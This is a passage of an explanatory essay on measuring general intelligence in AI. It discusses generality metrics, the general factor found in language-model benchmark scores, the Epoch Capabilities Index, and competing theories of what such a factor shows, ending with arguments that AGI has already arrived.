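A system can also be general without being very capable, like an assistant that does many simple things and nothing difficult. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to measure generality and capability separately. It defines a system as fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty, whatever that level is.

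They first show why an even set of scores is not enough to establish generality. Two imaginary agents each solve 15 of 24 problems, which a tester has grouped into six tasks. The first agent solves at least one problem in every task, while the second fails two tasks completely, so the first looks more general. But if the tester regroups the same problems by subject, the first agent has failed everything in one of the four subjects. The second agent consistently solves easy problems and fails mainly at hard ones. The first agent looked more general only because of how the tester had sorted the problems.

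Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore sort problems by difficulty. Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that a system solves. Its capability Ψ is the area under this curve, and a second quantity, M, gives extra weight to successes on harder tasks:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh  and  M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh.

From these they calculate the spread S and the generality Γ:

S = √(2M − Ψ²)  and  Γ = 1/S.

The following systems face tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10.

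| What the system solves | Capability Ψ | M | Spread S | Generality Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to difficulty 5, nothing above | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | infinite |
| Half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Nothing up to difficulty 5, everything above | 5 | 37.5 | 7.07 | 0.14 |

All three have the same capability, but only the first is fully general, because if it solves a task, it also solves every easier one. The measure does not reflect strength, and by this formula a system that solves no tasks also has infinite generality. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), which contains an earlier version of the measure, warns that two systems with equal generality can behave very differently. If two systems are both fully general, the more capable one dominates the other, meaning that it solves every task the other solves.

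Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 48 people with 12 computer programs on puzzles in which the solver continues a series of letters or fills a gap in it. Two programs based on arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the people. An average score would hide this narrowness, because the programs could solve some difficult series that followed the pattern they were built around but failed on simple series that followed a different one.

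Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also gave 23 maze puzzles to 496 people. No single statistical factor accounted for more than about 12% of the variation in their results, yet some individuals were very general. The correlation between capability and generality was only 0.03. Of 13 analyses of people, other animals and programs, only one, on sorting iris flowers into species, showed generality falling markedly as capability rose. If Kelly's trade-off were severe, that pattern might be more common. However, several analyses covered only one kind of task, such as mazes, so they reveal little about trade-offs between, say, mathematics and conversation.

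Kelly could also object that the measure brings back a single scale, this time of difficulty. Long multiplication is easy for a calculator and hard for a person, while the reverse is true of recognising a friend's face. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues would prefer to define difficulty by the resources a task requires. For the letter puzzles, they used a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that also accounts for running time, and it predicted well which puzzles people found hard. But for the iris flowers, changing the measure of difficulty changed which program scored highest for generality. Until someone develops the universal measure of difficulty they hope for, a generality score is only as objective as the difficulty ratings it uses.

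### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel accept most of what Kelly says about dimensions and still believe in general intelligence. In a 2023 blog post, *Strange Intelligence, Strange Philosophy*, Schwitzgebel credited the basic idea to Chilson, then a PhD student. Chilson wanted to discard the scale from subhuman to human to superhuman, and expected AI systems to keep combining serious deficits with superhuman skills.

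Chilson and Schwitzgebel develop the idea in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Suppose someone divides all thinking into types of task, gives each type a weight, and calculates that a system has an intelligence of 3.56. Another researcher could choose equally plausible weights and get a very different number. This is the same problem as with A and B, but with a huge number of possible goals and environments instead of three tests. They conclude that general intelligence is a matter of degree along many dimensions, and that any way of reducing it to one quantity involves arbitrary choices.

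They still accept some comparisons, and write that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. That judgement holds for nearly any weighting of abilities, so it is safe to make without a scale. They also think apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, so a system can have it without matching people.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel regard an AI's mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle as a blind spot, comparable to an optical illusion in people, and think that such an error cannot refute general intelligence on its own. On a single scale of intelligence, the same error would place the AI far below us, because no person would make it. If ability has many dimensions, a high IQ score likewise doesn't establish that a machine has a broad range of abilities, even if it is a good sign that a person does.

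Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict that people will probably keep some advantages as long as AI's architecture differs from ours. This forecast is reasonable, but it does not follow from the rest of their view, because a machine with a very different design could be worse than us at some things or better at everything by widely varying amounts. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a paper on "alien" AI minds, notes that on several accounts of machine intelligence, a system can be radically non-human and still comparable with people in reasoning, planning or learning. Kelly remarks that such minds will be different rather than smarter, but they could be both.

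Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case against a single number also depends partly on how strongly test scores for different abilities correlate. They say a linear scale loses a huge amount of information to the extent that these correlations are weak. If the correlations turned out to be strong, one number could be a useful summary, even though the choice of weights would still be somewhat arbitrary.

*No single scale* is thus compatible with a general-purpose machine, even one that is better than people at everything people care about. Language models do not refute that claim merely by being good at many things, but the claim does not support *no general machine*.

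## The general factor in language-model test scores

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. Spearman explained it by proposing a single variable, general intelligence or *g*, that affects performance on every test. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that later researchers have found the pattern in many populations and cultures, and that *g* typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. Versions of *g* calculated from different sets of tests also correlate with each other above 0.95, so the statistic does not depend much on which tests psychologists choose. Its cause is still disputed, but anyone can calculate it from a table of test scores, including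 the scores of language models.

### How factor analysis works

A correlation of 1 between two tests means that the scores rise and fall in perfect step, and a correlation of 0 means that a high score on one gives no hint of a high score on the other. Factor analysis takes the correlations between all pairs of tests in a set and looks for a few underlying variables that could account for them. The simplest method, principal component analysis, has three steps:

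1. Rescale every test so that its scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it measures how much the test-takers differ. With K tests, the total variance is K.
2. Combine each test-taker's scores into a weighted sum, where the squares of the weights add up to 1. Choose the weights that spread the test-takers out as much as possible. This sum is the first principal component.
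3. Divide the variance of the component by K. The result is the share of the variance that the component explains.

The calculation is easy if every pair of tests has the same positive correlation, r. Equal weights of 1/√K are then the best choice. The plain sum of the K scores has a variance of K + K(K − 1)r, because each test contributes 1 and each test's link with each other test contributes r. The weights divide this by K, which leaves 1 + (K − 1)r, so the share is

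(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

Five tests that all correlate at 0.875 give (1 + 3.5)/5, or 90%.

| Correlation between tests | Share with 4 tests | Share with 5 tests | Share with 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 20% | 8% |
| 0.50 | 62.5% | 60% | 54% |
| 0.75 | 81% | 80% | 77% |
| 0.90 | 92.5% | 92% | 91% |

The first principal component explains some of the variance even when tests are unrelated, and its share is larger with fewer tests if the average correlation is the same. The average correlation is therefore a fairer way to compare studies. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reviews earlier work and puts this average at about 0.45 to 0.50 for people across a wide range of tests. With twelve tests, that would give a share of 50–54%, in the middle of the usual range for *g*.

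Factor analysis in the strict sense treats each score as partly the result of common factors and partly the result of something peculiar to that test, such as its wording. A test's loading is its correlation with the factor, and the square of the loading is the share of that test's variance that the factor explains. If every pair of tests correlates at r, a single factor explains exactly r of the total variance, slightly less than the first principal component does.

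The analyst also has to decide how many factors to keep. In a common method called parallel analysis, a computer repeats the calculation thousands of times, each time shuffling the scores on each test among the test-takers to remove any real relationship between the tests. The analyst keeps a factor only if it explains more of the variation in scores than the corresponding factor does in 95% of the shuffles.

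### 591 models on twelve tests

Ilić and Gignac ran the largest of these analyses. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies until 591 remained. Two samples filtered less strictly, of 1,599 and 2,415 models, gave very similar results. Most of the models were small, and the median model had about 7 billion weights.

Nine of the twelve tests came from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from law to medical genetics. The other three were GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems; HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene; and WinoGrande, in which it chooses which of two nouns completes a sentence.

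All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, and they averaged 0.73. By the formula above, the first principal component must explain at least 75% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac reported a lower figure, 66%, because they used a model with a general factor and a second, smaller factor that only the knowledge and reading tests shared. They had expected four such smaller factors, following a standard classification of human abilities, but the data did not support that structure. The test that combined algebra, statistics and econometrics had the highest loading on the general factor, 0.96.

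The correlations are considerably stronger than in people, though part of the difference comes from the tests. Some had more than a thousand questions, and a language model does not get tired, so chance affected the scores very little. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests were also fairly similar, since most came from one benchmark and none involved spatial reasoning. But even the verbal parts of the Wechsler scales, a widely used family of IQ tests, correlate with one another at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people.

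Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" to avoid deciding whether it reflected intelligence or achievement (expertise that a model gains by training on similar material). Krakauer writes that they settled on achievement, but they said the question was still open.

### Analyses with more than one factor

Ryan Burnell and colleagues had reached a different result in 2023, in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*. They analysed 29 models on tasks from HELM, a Stanford set of benchmarks, and found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. With only 29 models, a few unusual ones can greatly affect the number of factors found.

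In 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues used principal component analysis to compress each model's benchmark scores into a short list of numbers, called a capability vector, which they used to predict the model's performance on other tasks. The approach relies on a few dimensions capturing most of the variation in the scores.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, criticises both methods for not separating a model's abilities from its size. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences abilities and abilities influence scores, with some allowance for measurement error. When Kearns fitted it to results from a public leaderboard of open models, the dominant factor disappeared, and the estimated abilities predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than Ruan's method did. This is a reason to doubt that the factor is a separate ability,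 but the correlations remain just as strong. Whatever their source, users can still rely on them to judge whether a model that is good at law is likely to be good at arithmetic.

### The rise and fall of G

Krakauer, a complexity scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, asked whether the general factor had changed as the technology developed. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released from February 2019 to December 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing because old models had not been tested on new benchmarks and developers had stopped reporting results on old ones. Eight benchmarks had enough overlap to compare, and all 28 correlations between them were positive, averaging 0.82.

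The main analysis used five tests: MMLU, GSM8K, the competition mathematics problems in MATH, the programming exercises in HumanEval, and the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. Nineteen models had scores on all five, and the first component explained 90% of the variance.

Improvement over time inflates this figure. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both increase with age, and scores on two unrelated benchmarks would also correlate if developers improved both every year. Krakauer therefore fitted a straight line to the scores on each test over time and analysed how far each model's score was above or below the line. The average correlation was then 0.71, and the first component explained 77% of the variance. So a model that did unusually well on one test for its date usually did well on the others too.

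He also divided the models into four periods and analysed each one separately on four tests, leaving out GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period began with the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which developers train to write out many intermediate steps before answering. Krakauer's explanation is that companies first improved their models in the same way, with bigger networks and more text, which raised every ability together, and then began to specialise. He thinks AI is becoming more like a society of minds than a single general intelligence, which is close to what Kelly predicted.

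However, the 64% comes from four models, and Krakauer treats it as a description rather than a statistical finding. When he shuffled the scores of seven models on four tests to remove any real relationship between the tests, one shuffle in twenty still gave a first component of at least 64%. With four models, chance would produce such a figure more often. The result is therefore compatible with no general factor and with one as strong as before.

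The full set of five tests gives better evidence for a fall. On these, the share went from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each. Krakauer considers this a real divergence between models. The shuffling test shows that each figure is higher than chance would produce, but it doesn't test whether the difference between them could be due to chance. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the periods. As more models score near the top of a test, they have less room to differ, so the correlations can shrink even if the underlying abilities are as closely related as before. When he pooled the models from all periods, the first component on the four tests still explained 93% of the variance. No second factor passed the shuffling test in any analysis.

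The choice of tests may matter more than the date. When Krakauer added MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, only nine models had complete scores, and the share fell to 62%. In that small sample, HumanEval and MMLU-Pro had a correlation of 0.04, so skill at short programming exercises was almost unrelated to performance on hard exam questions.

Krakauer also subtracted the general component from the scores on the five tests. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concluded that models trade one ability off against another. But the subtraction itself produces most of this pattern. Because the five tests had almost equal weights, subtracting the component is much like subtracting each model's own average, and a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on another. With K tests, this alone makes the remaining correlations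 average about −1/(K − 1), which is −0.25 for five tests, even if there is no trade-off between abilities.

Scores on MATH and GPQA Diamond were still positively correlated after the subtraction, as were scores on GSM8K and HumanEval. The first pair may share a smaller factor for difficult reasoning, and the second pair one for routine calculation and coding, much as people have verbal and spatial abilities as well as *g*.

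### One factor across 156 models

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed a much larger sample from the same year as Krakauer's paper. They took scores from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis for 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76.

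This result is stronger than Krakauer's 64% by more than the percentages suggest. A factor that explains 75% of the variance implies an average correlation of about 0.75, compared with 0.43 for Krakauer's last four models. The larger study deserves far more weight because it has 39 times as many models and more than twice as many tests. It also almost certainly includes many reasoning models, since these had been on sale for over a year.

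The study by Haznitrama and colleagues does not rule out a decline in the factor's strength, though. Its 156 models range from weak to strong, which raises the correlations, and the study did not control for release date. The factor could be strong across the whole range but weaker among leading models released around the same time. Settling the matter would require giving a varied set of difficult tests to several dozen models released within a few months of each other.

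Haznitrama and colleagues also checked whether a model's average on familiar benchmarks predicts its score on quite different tests, which would count against Kelly. They adapted three tests that psychologists use to examine people:

- In Raven's Progressive Matrices, the test-taker works out the pattern in a three-by-three grid and fills in the missing cell.
- In a spatial working memory test, the test-taker searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes that cannot contain one.
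- In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the test-taker sorts cards by an unstated rule, such as colour or shape, and has to notice from feedback when the rule changes.

Ten models took all three tests in several versions, some in text and some with pictures. Their overall scores correlated at 0.86 with their averages on 11 standard benchmarks. Even with only ten models, this is strong evidence that abilities are related.

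The picture version of Raven's matrices was an exception. Its correlation with the benchmark average was only 0.09, but its correlation with ARC-AGI 2, another set of visual puzzles, was 0.87 among the six models with scores on both. Visual reasoning may therefore be a partly separate ability that mostly textual benchmarks miss. With so few models, however, a true correlation of 0.5 with the average could plausibly have produced the observed 0.09.

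### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known attempt to put all models on one scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It is meant to compare models from different years, which no single test can do. Models from 2020 score zero on today's hardest benchmarks, and today's models get nearly everything right on the benchmarks of 2020.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They give each model *m* a capability C, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

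score(m, b) = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a high slope means scores climb quickly from near zero to near perfect as capability increases. Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Since only differences between C and D matter, they set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0, and they set its slope to 1. They estimated a capability of 1.60 for the original GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5, so the equation gives WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%.

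Two models can be compared even if they have never taken the same test. For example, if a middling model has taken an easy benchmark that an old model also took, and a hard benchmark that a new model also took, its scores link the other two. Ho and colleagues needed only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores for their 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

Like Legg and Hutter's formula, the equation is built to yield one number, so only its accuracy can be evidence for a single scale. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, its predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation. Ho and colleagues also compared the index with an outside measure, the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a person. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in task length (on a logarithmic scale), while the typical single benchmark accounted for 62%. The index and task length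 both rise over time, so some of their agreement reflects general progress.

They say that one number cannot fully capture a model's abilities. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a software engineering benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It requires at least four benchmark results for each model and was combining 41 benchmarks by June 2026. The following scores come from a table Epoch AI published in 2026.

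| Model | Release | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Lee later reported a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, listed GPT-6 Astra at 169 and Claude Fable 5.2 at a record 174. GPT-6 Astra's score probably changed because Epoch refits the whole index as new results arrive, which shifts earlier scores.

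Scores on the index have no absolute meaning, so a score of 174 does not mean that a model is 16% more capable than one at 150. A high score also does not show that a model is good enough for a given job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none of them, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard for an employee.

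As a claim about measurement, the strong form of *no single scale* says that scores on different tests are unrelated. Language models' scores count against this. On the mostly textual tests that developers use, one number summarises the differences between models better than *g* summarises the differences between people. Kelly's more modest point, that intelligence has several dimensions, still stands, because about a quarter of the variation lies outside the general factor and performance on visual puzzles may depend on something else.

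## What a general factor does and does not show

A general factor summarises correlations between scores, which can have many causes. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistical variable, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that would explain those correlations. Psychologists have argued for over a century about whether psychological *g* exists.

*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with thermometers and economic indexes. Cheap thermometers in many places give correlated readings because temperature causes all of them. An economic index summarises many figures in one number but doesn't cause any of them. A table of test scores looks much the same whether *g* causes the scores, as temperature causes the readings, or only summarises them, as an index does.

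### Thomson's sampling theory

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear without a general ability. He assumed that the mind contains many independent abilities, later called bonds, and that each test draws on a sample of them.

Suppose there are 1,000 such abilities, all varying equally from person to person. Each test draws on a random 500, and a person's score is the sum of their levels on those 500. Two tests will then share about 250 abilities. The expected correlation between their scores is the number of shared abilities divided by the number each test draws on, 250/500, or 0.5. If the tests draw on different fractions of the abilities, *p* and *q*, the expected correlation is √(pq).

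With five such tests, the first principal component explains 60% of the variance, at the top of the usual range for people, even though no ability is general. Each ability has a one in 32 chance of being used in all five tests, so the tests share only about 31 abilities, which make up about 6% of each test. With ten tests, the expected number of shared abilities drops to about one, but the correlations stay at 0.5.

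The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2007), in *g, a Statistical Myth*, simulated a less tidy version in which 1,000 people took 11 tests, which drew on different numbers of abilities from a total of 2,766. In one run, a single factor accounted for 48% of the variance, and the scores passed a standard check that one factor was enough. That percentage was unusually high, as the average over 1,000 repetitions was 29%. Shalizi also points out that whenever all the correlations between tests are positive, algebra guarantees a general factor on which every test loads positively. Finding such a factor therefore shows nothing beyond the fact that the scores correlate positively.

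Shalizi doesn't claim to have disproved psychological *g*. He compares factor analysis to a stopped watch, which may show the right time but gives no evidence about it. He also admits that Thomson's model works too well, because the tests he simulated with it passed a one-factor check that real intelligence tests such as the Wechsler scales fail.

### A defence of *g*

Shalizi had suggested that tests correlate because psychologists design them to. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a blog post, replies with examples of tests whose designers were not trying to measure *g*. The designers of the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson battery regarded the general factor as an artefact, but all 29 subtests still correlated positively, if sometimes very weakly (the lowest correlation was 0.046). When twins and their relatives took 42 tests from three separate batteries, all 861 correlations were positive. This is a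 good answer to Shalizi's suggestion but not to Thomson's theory, which also predicts positive correlations among tests that nobody chose to correlate.

The reply also argues that if *g* only reflected the abilities a battery sampled, different batteries should give different versions of it, but the versions agree almost perfectly. Random sampling can produce this agreement too. In the example with 1,000 abilities, a person's total on 20 tests would correlate at about 0.95 with their total on 20 different tests, because each total comes close to measuring all 1,000 abilities. The objection works only if the batteries draw on different sets of abilities, such as verbal abilities in one and spatial abilities in another.

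Brain damage may be harder for Thomson's theory to explain. If two skills correlate because they share many parts, an injury that destroys one should also harm the other, yet some patients lose one skill and keep the other. The reply quotes a comparison with two electric motors running off one battery. The motors slow down together as the battery runs down, but breaking one does not affect the other. Van der Maas and colleagues are unsure how robust the evidence for such objections is.

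The reply's best point is that sampling would explain *g* without disproving it. Height is the sum of the lengths of many bones, and we can still rank people by height. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) similarly argues that Thomson's bonds are slices of general ability, because any of them can help with any test. In the example above, the sum of a person's 1,000 abilities would correlate at 0.71 with their score on any one test, so it would be useful to know. But an engineer who wanted to raise that sum would have to improve a great many separate abilities.

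### Mutualism and process overlap

Another explanation is that abilities start out independent and help one another grow. *A dynamical model of general intelligence* (2006), by Han van der Maas and others, calls this mutualism and uses equations from ecology for species that benefit from each other's presence. In the model, each ability grows along an S-shaped curve towards its own limit, and growth in the other abilities pushes it further.

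If vocabulary and reasoning each end up at their own limit plus a quarter of the other's final level, someone with limits of 10 for vocabulary and 6 for reasoning reaches about 12.3 and 9.1. If the limits vary equally and are unrelated across people, the final levels still correlate at 0.47. Van der Maas and colleagues note that when all the interactions between abilities are equally strong, mutualism predicts exactly the same pattern of correlations as a single factor with equal loadings.

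Researchers can separate the two explanations by following people over time. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* analysed 785 people aged 14 to 25, most of whom took the tests twice, about 18 months apart. People who started with higher scores in either ability gained more in the other. Mutualism fitted these changes better than *g* theory did. This is stronger evidence than correlations from a single point in time, but it covers only two abilities over a short part of life.

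Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016. Under the theory, as described in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021), answering a test question requires some processes specific to its subject, such as spatial ones, and some that many subjects share, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. No single process is necessary for every question. Strength in one spatial process can make up for weakness in another, but it can't make up for a lapse of attention. If a person has a 90% chance of managing the spatial part of a puzzle and a 50% chance of managing the attention it requires, they solve it 45% of the time. Weak attention therefore limits scores on many different tests, which makes the scores correlate. The theory also explains why verbal tests correlate especially well with other verbal tests,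 which Thomson's random sampling does not. Its weakness is that it leaves the attention processes largely unspecified.

Language models may well have their own bottlenecks. A model that misreads instructions or puts its answers in the wrong format will lose marks in both law and arithmetic.

### Why the scores of language models would correlate anyway

A general factor is easier to produce in language models than in a sample of people, partly because companies design each new model to beat the last one, usually on tests they already know. In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounted for 47% of the variation in scores on GSM8K (school arithmetic) and 72% on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). Removing this trend weakened the factor, but all ten correlations between pairs of tests remained positive, from 0.47 for GSM8K and GPQA Diamond to 0.90 for GSM8K and HumanEval (programming exercises).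 Progress over time therefore explains only part of the factor, at least among these 19 models.

Size is a similar problem. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more weights had higher scores on the general factor, with diminishing returns. Suppose, for illustration, that size correlated at 0.6 with every test. The average correlation between tests in their data, 0.73, would then fall to (0.73 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36), or 0.58, among models of equal size. Size could explain the whole pattern only if it correlated at about 0.85 with every test. The dominant factor disappeared when Kearns allowed for size. This suggests that size matters a great deal, but the result depends on the assumptions in Kearns's statistical model.

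The meaning of such a result is less clear. Shalizi teaches students to run the same kind of analysis on cars. Engine size, weight, length, price and horsepower rise together, and the leading factor is roughly the size of the car. Size is real and explains a lot, though it would be odd to call it a hidden general ability. If bigger models are better at everything, comparing only models of equal size removes what makes some of them better overall. Controlling for size can show whether anything else links the abilities, but it can't show that the link through size is spurious.

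Overlapping training data can make scores in different subjects correlate even if the subjects share no skill. Suppose three companies train models on 20%, 50% and 80% of a bank of exam questions and answers that covers every subject equally. If the models only memorise, their scores will be about 20%, 50% and 80% in every subject, and a single factor will explain nearly all the variation. Real models do more than memorise, but many learn from much the same web pages, and a developer who collects more text usually gets more on both law and chemistry. This explanation is close to Thomson's theory, with pieces of text in place of bonds.

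Tredoux prefers a deeper explanation, that machine intelligence works by transforming problems that look different into the same problem. He mentions embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network converts its input into. This could be right, but representing different problems in the same format is weak evidence that the same skill solves them. A computer stores both music and tax returns as strings of bits, but still needs different programs to handle them.

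The choice of tests also limits what the factor can show. Ilić and Gignac list seven broad human abilities that psychologists commonly study, but their benchmarks leave out three: short-term memory, visual processing and processing speed. A factor calculated from mostly written tests can't show whether a model that writes well also does well on tasks involving space or movement.

### Differences between models and the breadth of one model

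Even if all these problems were solved, a general factor would describe how models differ from one another, not how much any one of them can do.

In a hypothetical example, four calculators, A to D, and four language models, E to H, take the same tests of law, medicine and programming. Each test has 100 questions, ten of which need only arithmetic, such as adding up damages or working out a dose. The calculators can answer only some of those ten.

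| System | Law | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| E | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| F | 96 | 94 | 94 |
| G | 94 | 96 | 94 |
| H | 94 | 94 | 96 |

Among the calculators, every correlation is 1 and a single factor explains all the variance, although they can only do sums. Among the language models, every correlation is 0 and the first component explains one third of the variance, the lowest share possible with three tests, yet each model gets at least 94% in every subject. If we analysed all eight systems together, the factor would be almost perfect again, because the gap between the two groups would far outweigh all other differences in the scores.

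Similar mismatches occur in people. In the maze experiment by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, no factor explained much of the variation between people, but some individuals were very general. Van der Maas and colleagues warn that one factor across a population doesn't imply one intelligence module in each brain. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues make a related distinction between day-to-day variation in one person's performance and differences in ability between people in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (2020).

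Gignac and Szodorai proposed in 2024 that "artificial general intelligence" should refer to the positive manifold rather than to a human level of ability. According to Ilić and Gignac, they did so because psychologists find general intelligence among people at every level of ability. The proposal makes sense for comparing populations, but it gives strange results for machines. The four calculators would count as having artificial general intelligence, while the four language models would not. If only one AI existed and it could do everything a person can, nobody could calculate a correlation between its scores.

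The correlations refute the strong form of *no single scale* whatever their cause, since sampling, mutualism, bottlenecks and network size would all produce real correlations. But they don't establish that intelligence is one thing. The cause also affects how long a single number will remain useful. If the factor summarizes separate abilities, like an economic index, rather than measuring one property, like temperature, it could weaken as soon as developers stop improving all those abilities together.

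The general factor is the wrong kind of evidence for testing the forecast *no general machine*, because it could be strong even if every model were narrow, or weak even if every model were broad. A single machine with enough breadth would refute the forecast, so we have to look at what individual models can do.

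## General intelligence as breadth of skill

In everyday speech, calling someone generally intelligent mostly means that they can do many different things. The nearest technical notion is breadth, the range of tasks a system can already do at a given level. Breadth doesn't depend on how the system acquired its skills or whether a single ability underlies them. To measure it, we have to decide which tasks count and how well the system must do them, and people disagree about both. Most people who think AGI has arrived have breadth in mind.

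### The case from 2023

*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, by Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford, made the case early, when models still got simple arithmetic wrong. It described five ways in which the models of 2023 were general. These models covered any topic that people write about online, did many kinds of task, handled images as well as text, conversed in dozens of languages, and could do a new task from instructions in the prompt.

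The last of these matters most to the argument. Engineers who build a narrow system decide in advance what it will do and collect examples for each task, so even a system trained on many tasks is confined to the ones they thought of. A language model can attempt any task someone can describe. One of the essay's examples is a request for "equiantonyms", pairs of opposites with the same number of letters.

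Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but engineers could program it with loops and conditions, which made it general-purpose, unlike earlier calculating machines. Agüera y Arcas still distinguishes generality from skill. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general though barely articulate.

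The comparison with ENIAC makes the models look somewhat more capable than they are. Given enough memory and time, a general-purpose computer will run any program correctly, whereas a language model can attempt any task put into words but may fail. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed that the models were competent at nearly every information task that people can do, put into words and score. That claim was generous in 2023. They conceded that passing a law exam does not qualify a model to be a lawyer, since developers often tune models to the kinds of question on the test.

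The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within about a week in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023). He recalled that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had apparently thought in the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in a summer. But Minsky was making a forecast, while Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were describing systems that readers could try for themselves.

### The *Nature* comment

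Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks renewed the argument in *Nature* in early 2026, when the models were much stronger. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they require breadth, meaning ability across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those domains. They do not require perfection or mastery of every subject, because we don't demand either of people. They also do not require a human way of thinking, because that is an accident of our biology.

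They sort the evidence into three tiers:

1. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a separate experiment at UC San Diego, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans.
2. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
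3. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make.

Chen and colleagues judged that the leading models had reached the first two tiers, and concluded that if individual humans have general intelligence, so do the models. This is a good argument against anyone who accepts that people have general intelligence, but Chollet and LeCun deny it. In a passage that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran quoted in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Chen and colleagues set this view aside as "too disconnected from most AI discourse". They therefore assume that *no general human mind* is false rather than arguing against it.

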